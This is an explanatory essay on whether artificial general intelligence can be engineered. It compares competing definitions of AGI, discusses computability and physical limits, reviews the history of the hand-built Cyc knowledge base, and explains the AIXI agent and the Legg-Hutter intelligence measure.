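# Can a general intelligence be engineered? Design goals and their limits

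## What is being asked: general intelligence, design and kinds of limit

General intelligence is the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones for which nobody specifically prepared the system. People have it to some degree, and most machines do not. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with chess. If the rules changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

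Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with this ability. Unless another definition is named, AGI here means a machine that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Researchers have hoped to build one since the 1950s, and several of the largest AI companies now aim to do so. Whether anyone can build one on purpose depends partly on facts about computers and brains, and partly on the definition, since definitions differ so much that one system could meet some and fail others.

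### Six goals under one name

The oldest goal is to pass a test of conversation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Losing the game proves little, because, as Turing conceded, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose, much as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

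OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines its goal, AGI, in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must complete jobs better than people do, which requires much more than five minutes of plausible conversation. The definition doesn't restrict how they acquire their skills, so a large enough collection of separately trained specialists might qualify.

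*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. This standard is lower than OpenAI's on any single task, since matching an ordinary person is enough, but it also includes abilities that nobody pays for. Because current systems already outperform people at many tasks, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in much of what it does. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain.

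All three of these goals concern what a system can do when it is tested. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this is the wrong quantity to measure, because developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a lookup table for a video game, which stores a dense sample of possible situations with a good move for each and matches every new situation to the nearest stored one. The table could play superbly but would be no closer to learning anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills across a stated range of tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has already met.

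Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without using humans as the standard. An agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Nearly any game, problem or exam fits this form. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. No program can achieve the maximum score on this measure.

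Chollet rejects this kind of universality as a goal. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem, so a learner is good at some problems only because its built-in assumptions suit them. Human assumptions suit a narrow set of problems. For example, people pack shapes well in two dimensions, worse in three, and hardly at all in four. The theorem does not strictly apply to Legg and Hutter, since they do not average evenly. But an engineer still has to decide which tasks matter, and on this point Chollet's argument seems stronger. Even Genewein and colleagues, who use the Legg-Hutter scale as their reference, accept that a more specialized system may beat the theoretically perfect agent on any particular set of tests.

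*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) proposes the last goal, an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist does. It would have to choose useful experiments, plan and perform them, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against acting on what it already knows. Bennett counts the data and energy a system consumes as part of its adaptability. He also criticizes Chollet, as well as Legg and Hutter, for rating software by itself, because the same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which somebody judges the result.

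| Goal | Yardstick | Does it matter how the system got its skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing) | A person in typed conversation | No |
| Valuable work (OpenAI) | People at most paid work | No |
| Median human level (Genewein and colleagues) | An ordinary person on most cognitive tasks | No |
| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Human learners with comparable knowledge and experience | Yes, this is the whole measure |
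| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Reward over all computable environments | Partly, since the agent must discover what each environment rewards |
| Artificial scientist (Bennett) | A human scientist's range of adaptation | Yes, including data and energy used |

### Is the term too vague to be a goal?

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no precise meaning and that its definitions vary to suit the organizations trying to sell it. They point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, and to Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no one-sentence definition. They think this vagueness helps promoters raise enormous sums on a promise that nobody can check. OpenAI's recent statements do little to answer this criticism. In *Our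 principles*, Altman (2026) repeated that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

Specialists also reach opposite verdicts about the same systems. Musser collected several of these in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the early large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, holds that today's far stronger models still fall short, because a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet. They can reach different verdicts without disagreeing about any fact, because Agüera y Arcas judges systems by breadth and Bach judges them by something close to Chollet's efficiency. Musser adds that breadth and level of skill are separate dimensions, since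 a pocket calculator has superhuman skill at a narrow range of tasks.

Defenders of the term have two decent replies. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, an informal concept that is useful despite having no single agreed measure. We would expect people's scores in running, swimming and sit-ups to correlate, and it would be sensible to try to improve them. Genewein and colleagues reply that intelligence lies on a continuum, so researchers can study movement along it without fixing the point where AGI begins. These replies work for research, but an announcement that AGI has arrived, or a contract that takes effect when it does, needs a threshold. Hanna and Bender are right about that, though their objection does not hold against anyone who specifies the tasks, the measure and the required score.

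### What counts as designing it

"Design" is almost as ambiguous. In the narrowest sense, designing an intelligent machine means that people work out what it should do in each kind of situation and write rules for it to follow. Turing roughly estimated that about sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might produce enough to play the imitation game in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He added that a faster method seemed desirable.

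His quicker method was to design a learner. People would write the program of a child's mind, which is much simpler than an adult's, and then educate it with rewards, punishments and instructions in some language. They would write the learning procedure, and the behaviour would come out of the training. In 1958 the computer scientist Richard Friedberg described the choice in a passage that Chollet quotes: either people reduce activities such as translation or running an organization to an exact science, or they build a machine that can do things without being told precisely how.

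Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child program at the first attempt, so he proposed a still looser kind of design, in which people set up a search for the learner. The experimenter tries one child machine, sees how well it learns, changes it and tries again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, the changes as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, instead of waiting for a chance one.

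Many arguments against AGI apply to only one kind of design. If human common sense is too large or too tacit to put into rules, that rules out writing the behaviour by hand, but not building a machine that learns. The objection that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it applies more widely, since someone has to invent the learning procedure. But a search needs only a way to generate candidates and a way to tell better ones from worse ones. Turing deliberately allowed for a machine that works even though its constructors cannot satisfactorily describe how, and he expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. Such a machine would be built on purpose, though whether to call it "designed" is partly a matter of taste.

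### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Arguments about what machines can never do usually rest on a mathematical model that Turing published in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each symbol on the tape and each internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if that machine's table is written on its tape. Ordinary computers work on the same principle. So, speed and memory aside, the builder of an AGI needs to find the right program rather than invent a new kind of computer for every new ability.

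The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by following an "effective" method of calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) calls a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, yields its result in finitely many steps, and can be followed by a person using only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in an article also called *The Church-Turing Thesis*, cite as evidence that several mathematicians independently defined computability in 1936 and all arrived at the same class of functions, and that decades of attempts have produced no counterexample.

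A problem is computable if some program, given unlimited time and memory, solves it and eventually stops. The standard example of a problem that is not computable is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. If a program H could do this, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D would then loop forever if H outputs "stops", and stop if H outputs "runs forever". If D were given its own text, either output from H would be false, so H cannot exist.

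The original thesis concerns people who calculate by rule, not brains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading more into it. The philosopher John Searle wrote that it follows "trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain, but it doesn't follow without a physical version of the thesis. This version, which the encyclopedia names after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, states that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Whether this is true is an open question about the laws of physics. Mathematicians have described a wave that starts from computable conditions and develops in a way that no Turing machine can compute, but nobody knows whether such starting conditions can occur in nature.

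Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends a more cautious, "modest" version of the thesis, which concerns only what physical systems can compute, against "bold" versions that cover every physical process. Legg and Hutter point out that there is no evidence of anything in the universe that a Turing machine could not simulate. This is a fair reason to favor the physical thesis, but it falls well short of proof. Anyone who thinks the brain is an exception needs to say which process in it is uncomputable.

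Searle had a different reason for denying that a computer would have a mind just by running the right program. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese, so well that readers outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. The person understands none of it, and Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and still not understand a word. Neither position limits what a machine can do, since Searle assumes from the start that the room performs perfectly. The six goals are all about performance, so a machine could in principle meet any of them and it would still be an open question whether it understands anything or is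 conscious.

### The argument from evolution

The simplest reason to think that AGI is possible is that human brains already have general intelligence. Brains are physical objects produced by natural selection, which has no designer and no foresight. So the laws of physics permit at least one kind of generally intelligent system, and an unguided process can produce it. Anyone who rejects this argument has to deny either that human intelligence is general or that a physical brain produces it.

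Chollet denies that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense, which usefully narrows the argument. Evolution produced a broad ability that fits the human environment and extends surprisingly far beyond it, just as a body shaped for running on the savanna can also climb Everest and swim across lakes. The existence of humans therefore proves that intelligence at the level of a median human, or of a human scientist, is physically possible. It doesn't prove whether any system could do well in every computable environment, because no human does.

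The human case also doesn't establish that a digital computer can do the same job. That conclusion requires the physical Church-Turing thesis, or at least the weaker assumption that whatever makes brains intelligent is computable. Evolution took several billion years and an immense number of organisms to produce human intelligence, and we can't simply infer from its success how hard the task was. Any creatures who ask the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on nearly all the others, so they would observe the same success whether intelligence is easy to evolve or extremely unlikely.

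Evolution produced general intelligence, but engineers may not be able to do the same in a reasonable time. They have some advantages. They can aim their changes, as Turing pointed out, and they can select for intelligence directly, whereas evolution favoured it only where it helped organisms survive and reproduce. Aeroplanes are the usual encouraging precedent, since engineers achieved flight without copying birds in detail. However, neither this precedent nor the argument from evolution provides an estimate of how long the work would take or how much it would cost.

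### Four kinds of limit

Since physics evidently permits human-level intelligence, an argument that engineers cannot build it must identify a more specific obstacle. Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits that logic, computational complexity and physics place on any intelligent system. Particular designs, or architectures, also have their own limits.

Limits of logic are permanent, and faster hardware does not remove them. Two examples are the halting problem and the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Such a limit separates machines from people only if people are free of it, and nobody has shown that any person can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

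Limits on computing time concern problems that a program could solve in principle but not in any useful time. A problem is tractable if the time to solve it grows only polynomially with its size. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, then size 100 takes ten thousand steps. If it takes 2^n steps, size 100 takes about 10^30, which would keep a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second busy for some 40,000 years. Intractability results usually describe the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a problem, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do far better in practice. Chollet gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of points. The problem is NP-hard, and computer scientists expect no method for such problems to be fast in every case. Yet people who look at a map with a small number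 of points find nearly optimal routes, in a time that grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. They did far worse when researchers asked for the longest route instead. A proof of intractability therefore counts against a design goal only if the goal includes solving the hard instances.

Physics limits how fast signals travel, how much information fits into a given space, and how little energy a computation can use. The Landauer limit, for example, is the least energy needed to erase one bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Physical processes also take time, so an artificial scientist would have to wait for cells to grow unless it could simulate them precisely enough. Brains obey the same laws, so physics cannot rule out human-level intelligence, but it might still make a given level, speed or price unattainable with a given technology. Genewein and colleagues admit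 that it is hard to infer from such general limits whether any concrete ability is possible.

An architectural limit applies to a particular design. Deep Blue could not learn a new game however long it ran, and Genewein and colleagues write that current models are weak at lasting learning after the main training, at very long tasks, and at robust planning. More training or additional software around the model can fix some of these weaknesses, but others follow from the system's structure and will remain until someone changes it. A proof about one architecture can show that a particular system will never be an AGI, but extending the result to its successors takes more argument, because engineers can change the architecture.

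## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

In the early decades of AI research, most attempts at general intelligence used rules that people wrote by hand. The first ambitious attempt was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. They wanted a single method that would work on many kinds of problem, with the facts about each problem supplied separately. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described an early version.

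The method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new, smaller goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs start on the left peg and must end up on the right one, with an empty peg in the middle. The most important difference is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. Moving it to the right would fix that, but two smaller discs are on top of it, so the program's next goal is to get those two onto the middle peg. The smallest disc is in the way, so it has to move to the right peg first. Continuing this way solves the puzzle in seven moves.

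It works well because someone has told the program which differences matter and which actions reduce them. Without that guidance the program has to search blindly, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the solution, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 paths, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years. A rule of thumb that cuts the choices from ten to three leaves about 3.5 billion paths, which the same computer could check in a few seconds. But good rules of thumb are usually specific to a subject, so a general problem solver needs a lot of knowledge about particular subjects.

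The combinatorial explosion was central to the best-known verdict on AI of the time, James Lighthill's 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill held that AI had disappointed largely because methods that worked on toy problems broke down on bigger ones, and British funding for the field shrank afterwards. He was right about the explosion, though he was a distinguished hydrodynamicist and an outsider to AI. He presented his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The AI pioneer John McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the report referred to many authors but to no specific papers.

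### Priming the knowledge pump

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, had a similar disappointment but drew a different conclusion. In the 1970s he wrote a program called AM, which began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers, but eventually stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it stopped making discoveries too. Lenat decided that people keep making discoveries because they can draw analogies from a vast stock of common sense, and that a machine would need the same stock.

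In 1984 Lenat started Cyc (short for "encyclopedia") to give computers common sense. The hypothesis was that if people entered enough of it by hand, the system would understand ordinary text well enough to learn the rest by reading, and would eventually run experiments to discover things nobody knew. Lenat called the manual stage priming the knowledge pump. The project began at MCC, a research consortium of American companies, and moved in 1995 to its own company, Cycorp. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Lenat the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI, which works by manipulating explicit statements, succeed in practice.

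The team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon realized that it needed the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. For example, Lenat (1995) noted that you have to be awake to eat, that you can't remember events that have not happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books rarely state such things because every reader already knows them.

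### From an assertion to an answer

Cyc's staff wrote each piece of knowledge as an assertion in a formal language, CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the rule that people love their children, which in ordinary logical notation is:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, every person loves their children. To find assertions worth writing, the staff looked at random sentences and asked what the writer had taken for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. A reader can tell because horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each fact as general as they could. "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". They couldn't generalize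 this further, since objects can share an owner or a country of origin. Generalizing saved an enormous amount of work. A single rule about the biological classification of species, for instance, replaced something like a hundred million statements such as "a moose is not a mouse".

Every assertion belongs to a context, or microtheory, which holds the assumptions its assertions share. Cyc can therefore state that Jedi exist in the Star Wars microtheory and that they don't exist in the real-world one without contradiction. Assertions in a microtheory for 2023 don't each have to specify the year. Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories, and some were special cases of others.

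Lenat and Marcus show how the system would reason about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? An argument runs as follows:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so this person loves the girl.
2. She has never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she has accomplished it.
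4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

The program looks for a contradiction. It adds the statement "the person is not smiling" to its premises and combines them two at a time until it derives a statement and its negation. If the other premises are true, the added statement must be false. But those premises are true only by default, since some parents don't love their children and some happy people don't smile. So the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, and longer chains are weaker. If each of a hundred steps held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 37 per cent of the time.

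Cyc collected arguments for and against each answer and ranked them. In Lenat and Marcus's example, if Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home. But if he lives in Vitoria and most people there speak Basque at home, the more specific rule takes precedence, so he probably speaks Basque.

### What forty years of work produced

Turing's guess of sixty people for fifty years amounts to 3,000 person-years. Cyc came close to testing it. Lenat and Marcus put the project's labour at 2,000 person-years over four decades. Liu (2025) estimated from archival research in *Obituary for Cyc* that it had produced some 30 million assertions at a cost of about $200 million, or nearly seven dollars per assertion.

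Customers did use Cyc. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, worked on finding patients for clinical studies with Lucid, which sold Cyc commercially. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to return the patients with the reasons they matched. American intelligence and defence agencies paid for other work, including a terrorism database that ran from 2004 to 2008.

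One application that Lenat and Marcus describe used Cyc to explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Many of the links were just noise. For each link, the program looked for a chain of causes from the mutation to the disease. One chain ended in early osteoporosis and also implied slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

These are respectable uses of a large rule base, but none of them required general intelligence, and specialists still had to prepare the system for each new field. Lenat's best evidence of generality came from the Cleveland work, which needed about 120,000 new assertions, but 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already in its rule base. That is substantial reuse, but it doesn't show how well a smaller, specialized system would have done. In a 2015 article with the computer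 scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus himself had complained that outsiders could hardly judge what Cyc had achieved because nobody had published a systematic evaluation.

### Why the pump never started

Common sense was hard to write down partly because it is full of exceptions. The writer David Auerbach, quoted in *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, gives the example of the rule that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg, and a mutant might have five, so the rule has to become longer. Default rules help because people can use them without first listing every exception. But someone still has to enter each exception that matters, and exceptions have exceptions too. Lenat and Marcus note that teachers mostly sit and gym teachers don't, unless a particular gym teacher is recovering from an injury.

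Change causes a related difficulty, the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot paints a red block blue. We know that the block is still in the same place and the door is still shut, but neither fact follows from a rule that covers only what painting changes. A programmer could add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties that might mean nearly 100,000 rules. The usual remedy is to assume by default that things stay the same unless something changes them. Logicians have worked out precise versions of this for well-defined sets of actions, but for everyday life someone must still specify what changes what. An early version of Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because bronze remains bronze when it melts and nobody had entered the fact that a statue has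 to keep its shape. Cyc later used estimates of how long things last. For example, if you own a house today, you probably owned it two years ago, unless an event such as a divorce intervened. This works tolerably well for houses, but people still have to work out which events matter for everything else.

All of this made the knowledge laborious to enter. The staff checked each assertion by hand for accuracy, generality and the right microtheory, and Cycorp found that larger teams usually got less done in total, because their work became less coherent. The estimate of how many rules common sense required also rose, from one million to two and then four. Lenat explained why in a 1990s interview, WIRED's *CYC-O*: "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." At the time, he expected to need another 20 to 40 million items over the next decade. A later estimate was 100 million.

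More knowledge also made reasoning harder. Lenat wanted a language that could express almost anything people say, including statements about what one person believes about another's plans. No procedure can find every valid conclusion in a logic that expressive, and the general procedures that do exist are extremely slow. The combinatorial explosion had returned, since a single step of reasoning from Cyc's assertions could yield tens of billions of new conclusions. Cycorp dealt with this by writing more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One stored the full list of what lies inside what, so it could look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following dozens of links. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the staff noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off, which sometimes made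 Cyc a little faster and had no other effect.

These reasoners made Cyc usable, but people had to write them too. When Cyc was too slow in a new field, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such laborious steps, and often turned the answer into another reasoner.

Cyc's most damaging failure was that it never came to learn mainly by reading. Around 1990 Lenat expected that by 1995 people would have entered enough knowledge for it to do so, and in 2001 he expected Cyc to have learned everything humanity knows within about ten years. In 2015 he judged the groundwork 95 per cent complete. If the hypothesis were right, reading should by then have been replacing hand entry. Yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking every assertion by hand, and conceded that Cyc's grasp of ordinary language was often not good enough.

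### Lenat's defence

Lenat never accepted that learning from text could replace writing common sense down by hand. He argued that the most basic knowledge is missing from text because everyone already has it. For example, nobody writes that people believe cats can breathe. Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT wrongly answered a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes cats can breathe, and that it invented a journal article when a physician asked for a source. They argued that a system trained to produce plausible text will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, whereas Cyc could show every step of its reasoning and the origin of every fact.

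But they now wanted to join Cyc to a language model, so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses, instead of having Cyc do everything. The model would translate English into CycL, and Cyc would correct the translation and check whether it could already prove or disprove the statement. Cyc would also test the model's claims and generate millions of common-sense statements for training future models. An early trial of the translation step was only partly encouraging. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, translated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Its CycL looked roughly right, but the team noticed that it represented the date, rather than a person, as touching the object.

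This defence is now stronger on traceable reasoning than on missing knowledge. Language models still make things up, and a chain of explicit premises is easier to check than a fluent paragraph. But current models routinely answer questions like the one about cats, so text evidently contains enough indirect evidence for a system to learn much of what nobody bothers to write. Other researchers also had little chance to build on Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which shares many of Lenat's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this may be partly because the system was closed.

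### Does Cyc prove the bitter lesson?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built what they knew into their systems. This helped for a while, but those systems then lost to ones that relied more on large-scale search or learning. The lesson is bitter because the knowledge is usually correct and the researchers are proud of it.

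Cyc fits this account in one important respect, because it had no good way to turn faster computers into more ability. People wrote the assertions by hand, at a rate that faster hardware barely changed. Faster hardware also did little for the general theorem prover. If a proof search has ten choices at each step, a computer a million times faster can search only six steps deeper in the same time.

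However, Cyc is weaker evidence for a general law than chess or Go. It was one project, with one team and one kind of logic, and it never competed with learned systems on public benchmarks. Perhaps an open project, or one that used probabilities throughout, would have got further. I give little weight to the defence that Cyc reached less than a third of the 100 million assertions Lenat once thought necessary, since he had said it was nearly ready to learn on its own when it had far fewer.

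The success of the rival approach is better evidence for Sutton. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and nothing in Cyc's history counts against that. Lenat's mistake was to plan Cyc on the assumption that a machine must have common sense before it can learn much from text. Language models started with text and acquired much of their common sense from it.

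## AIXI: a perfect general agent that cannot be built

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, starts with no knowledge of the world, unlike Cyc, whose builders supplied knowledge first and hoped that learning would follow. It consists of a rule for learning and a rule for choosing actions, and it has unlimited computing power. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the probabilities the agent uses.

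Designing a general intelligence would not be trivial even with unlimited computing power. A machine with that power could play perfect chess by checking every possible game. But Hutter explained in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because those problems are difficult even to state exactly. He proposed AIXI as an exact statement of the whole problem and left the amount of computation required for later.

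### Prediction with every program at once

The learning half of AIXI is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The data are a string of bits, and the hypotheses are all the programs that a universal Turing machine can run. A program fits if its output begins with the bits seen so far. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight.

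Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only four programs are short enough to matter. The lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Fits 010101? | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 8 bits | 1/256 | No | |
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | Yes | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 0 for ever | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | Yes | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 for ever | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | Yes | 1 |

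The first program began with the largest weight, but the second bit ruled it out. Programs that print 0 next hold 33/34 of the remaining weight, so the probability of a 0 is about 97 per cent. If a 1 comes instead, only the last program remains, and every later prediction is a 1.

If some program really does generate the data, this method makes few mistakes. Let pₜ be the probability that it gave to the bit that actually came at step t. Hutter derives the bound

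Σ (1 − pₜ)² ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K

where the sum runs over all steps, and K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Every time the predictor gives the correct bit no more than an even chance, the left side grows by at least a quarter. This can therefore happen at most about 1.4 × K times. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, there will be fewer than 1,400 such mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

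### Adding actions and rewards

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what it sees next, so AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards as output. A program stays in the mixture as long as it reproduces every observation and reward so far, given the actions the agent took.

The agent also has to plan, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none, but after climbing it slides down and gets a large reward. All rewards halve with each turn, yet a climb and a slide still earn over five times as much as two rests. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will keep choosing to rest.

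An agent that plans with a mixture of hypotheses also works out when to experiment. Suppose it has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the programs in which it gives 1 have 30 per cent of the weight. With one press left, A is better, because its expected reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. With ten presses left, pressing A every time gives 5 in total, while trying B once and then staying with the better button gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.15 on average. So the agent tries B without needing a separate instruction to explore.

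At step t, an AIXI agent that plans as far as step n chooses

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₙ) Σ(oₙrₙ) [rₜ + … + rₙ] × M

where M = Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₙ) = o₁r₁…oₙrₙ

Here a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at each step. U is a universal Turing machine, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Σ is a sum over whatever is in the brackets after it, max is the highest value that can be reached by choosing the action in brackets, and argmax is the action that reaches it. M is the total weight of the programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₙ with exactly those observations and rewards. Steps before t have already happened, so programs that contradict them contribute nothing.

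The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, it adds up the rewards and multiplies the sum by the weight of the programs that predict that future. It then works backwards from step n. At each step, it adds up the results over everything the environment might do and keeps the action with the highest total.

AIXI is optimal on average, but not in every world. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but a yes in the thirteenth round gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive by luck. AIXI has no protection against such a world, because nothing in the first twelve rounds indicates that the thirteenth will be different.

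### The Legg-Hutter score

The intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter proposed comes from the same mathematics. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the score and π is the agent, a rule that picks an action for any history. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI has the highest possible score if it and the score use the same universal machine.

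Deep Blue scores very low on this scale because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that records the rewards that followed each action, repeats the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment.

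However, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make the score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though almost all environments are more complex than that. Medicine or conversation surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so skill at them would barely affect the score. A defender could reply that there may be as many as 10^30 environments within the 100-bit limit, and that no agent could do well in most of them without a general ability to learn. That seems right for very high scores, but the weighting still makes the scale a poor guide to the abilities people want.

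### Why no program can be AIXI

To calculate M, a machine would have to identify every program that reproduces the agent's history. It could run all programs side by side, but after a billion steps some would still have printed nothing. No general method can determine whether those programs will eventually print the right bits or run forever, because such a method would solve the halting problem. The machine therefore only ever has a lower bound on M, and a program that finishes late could change which action is best. Hutter notes that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. But it settles extremely slowly, and nobody can ever be sure that it has.

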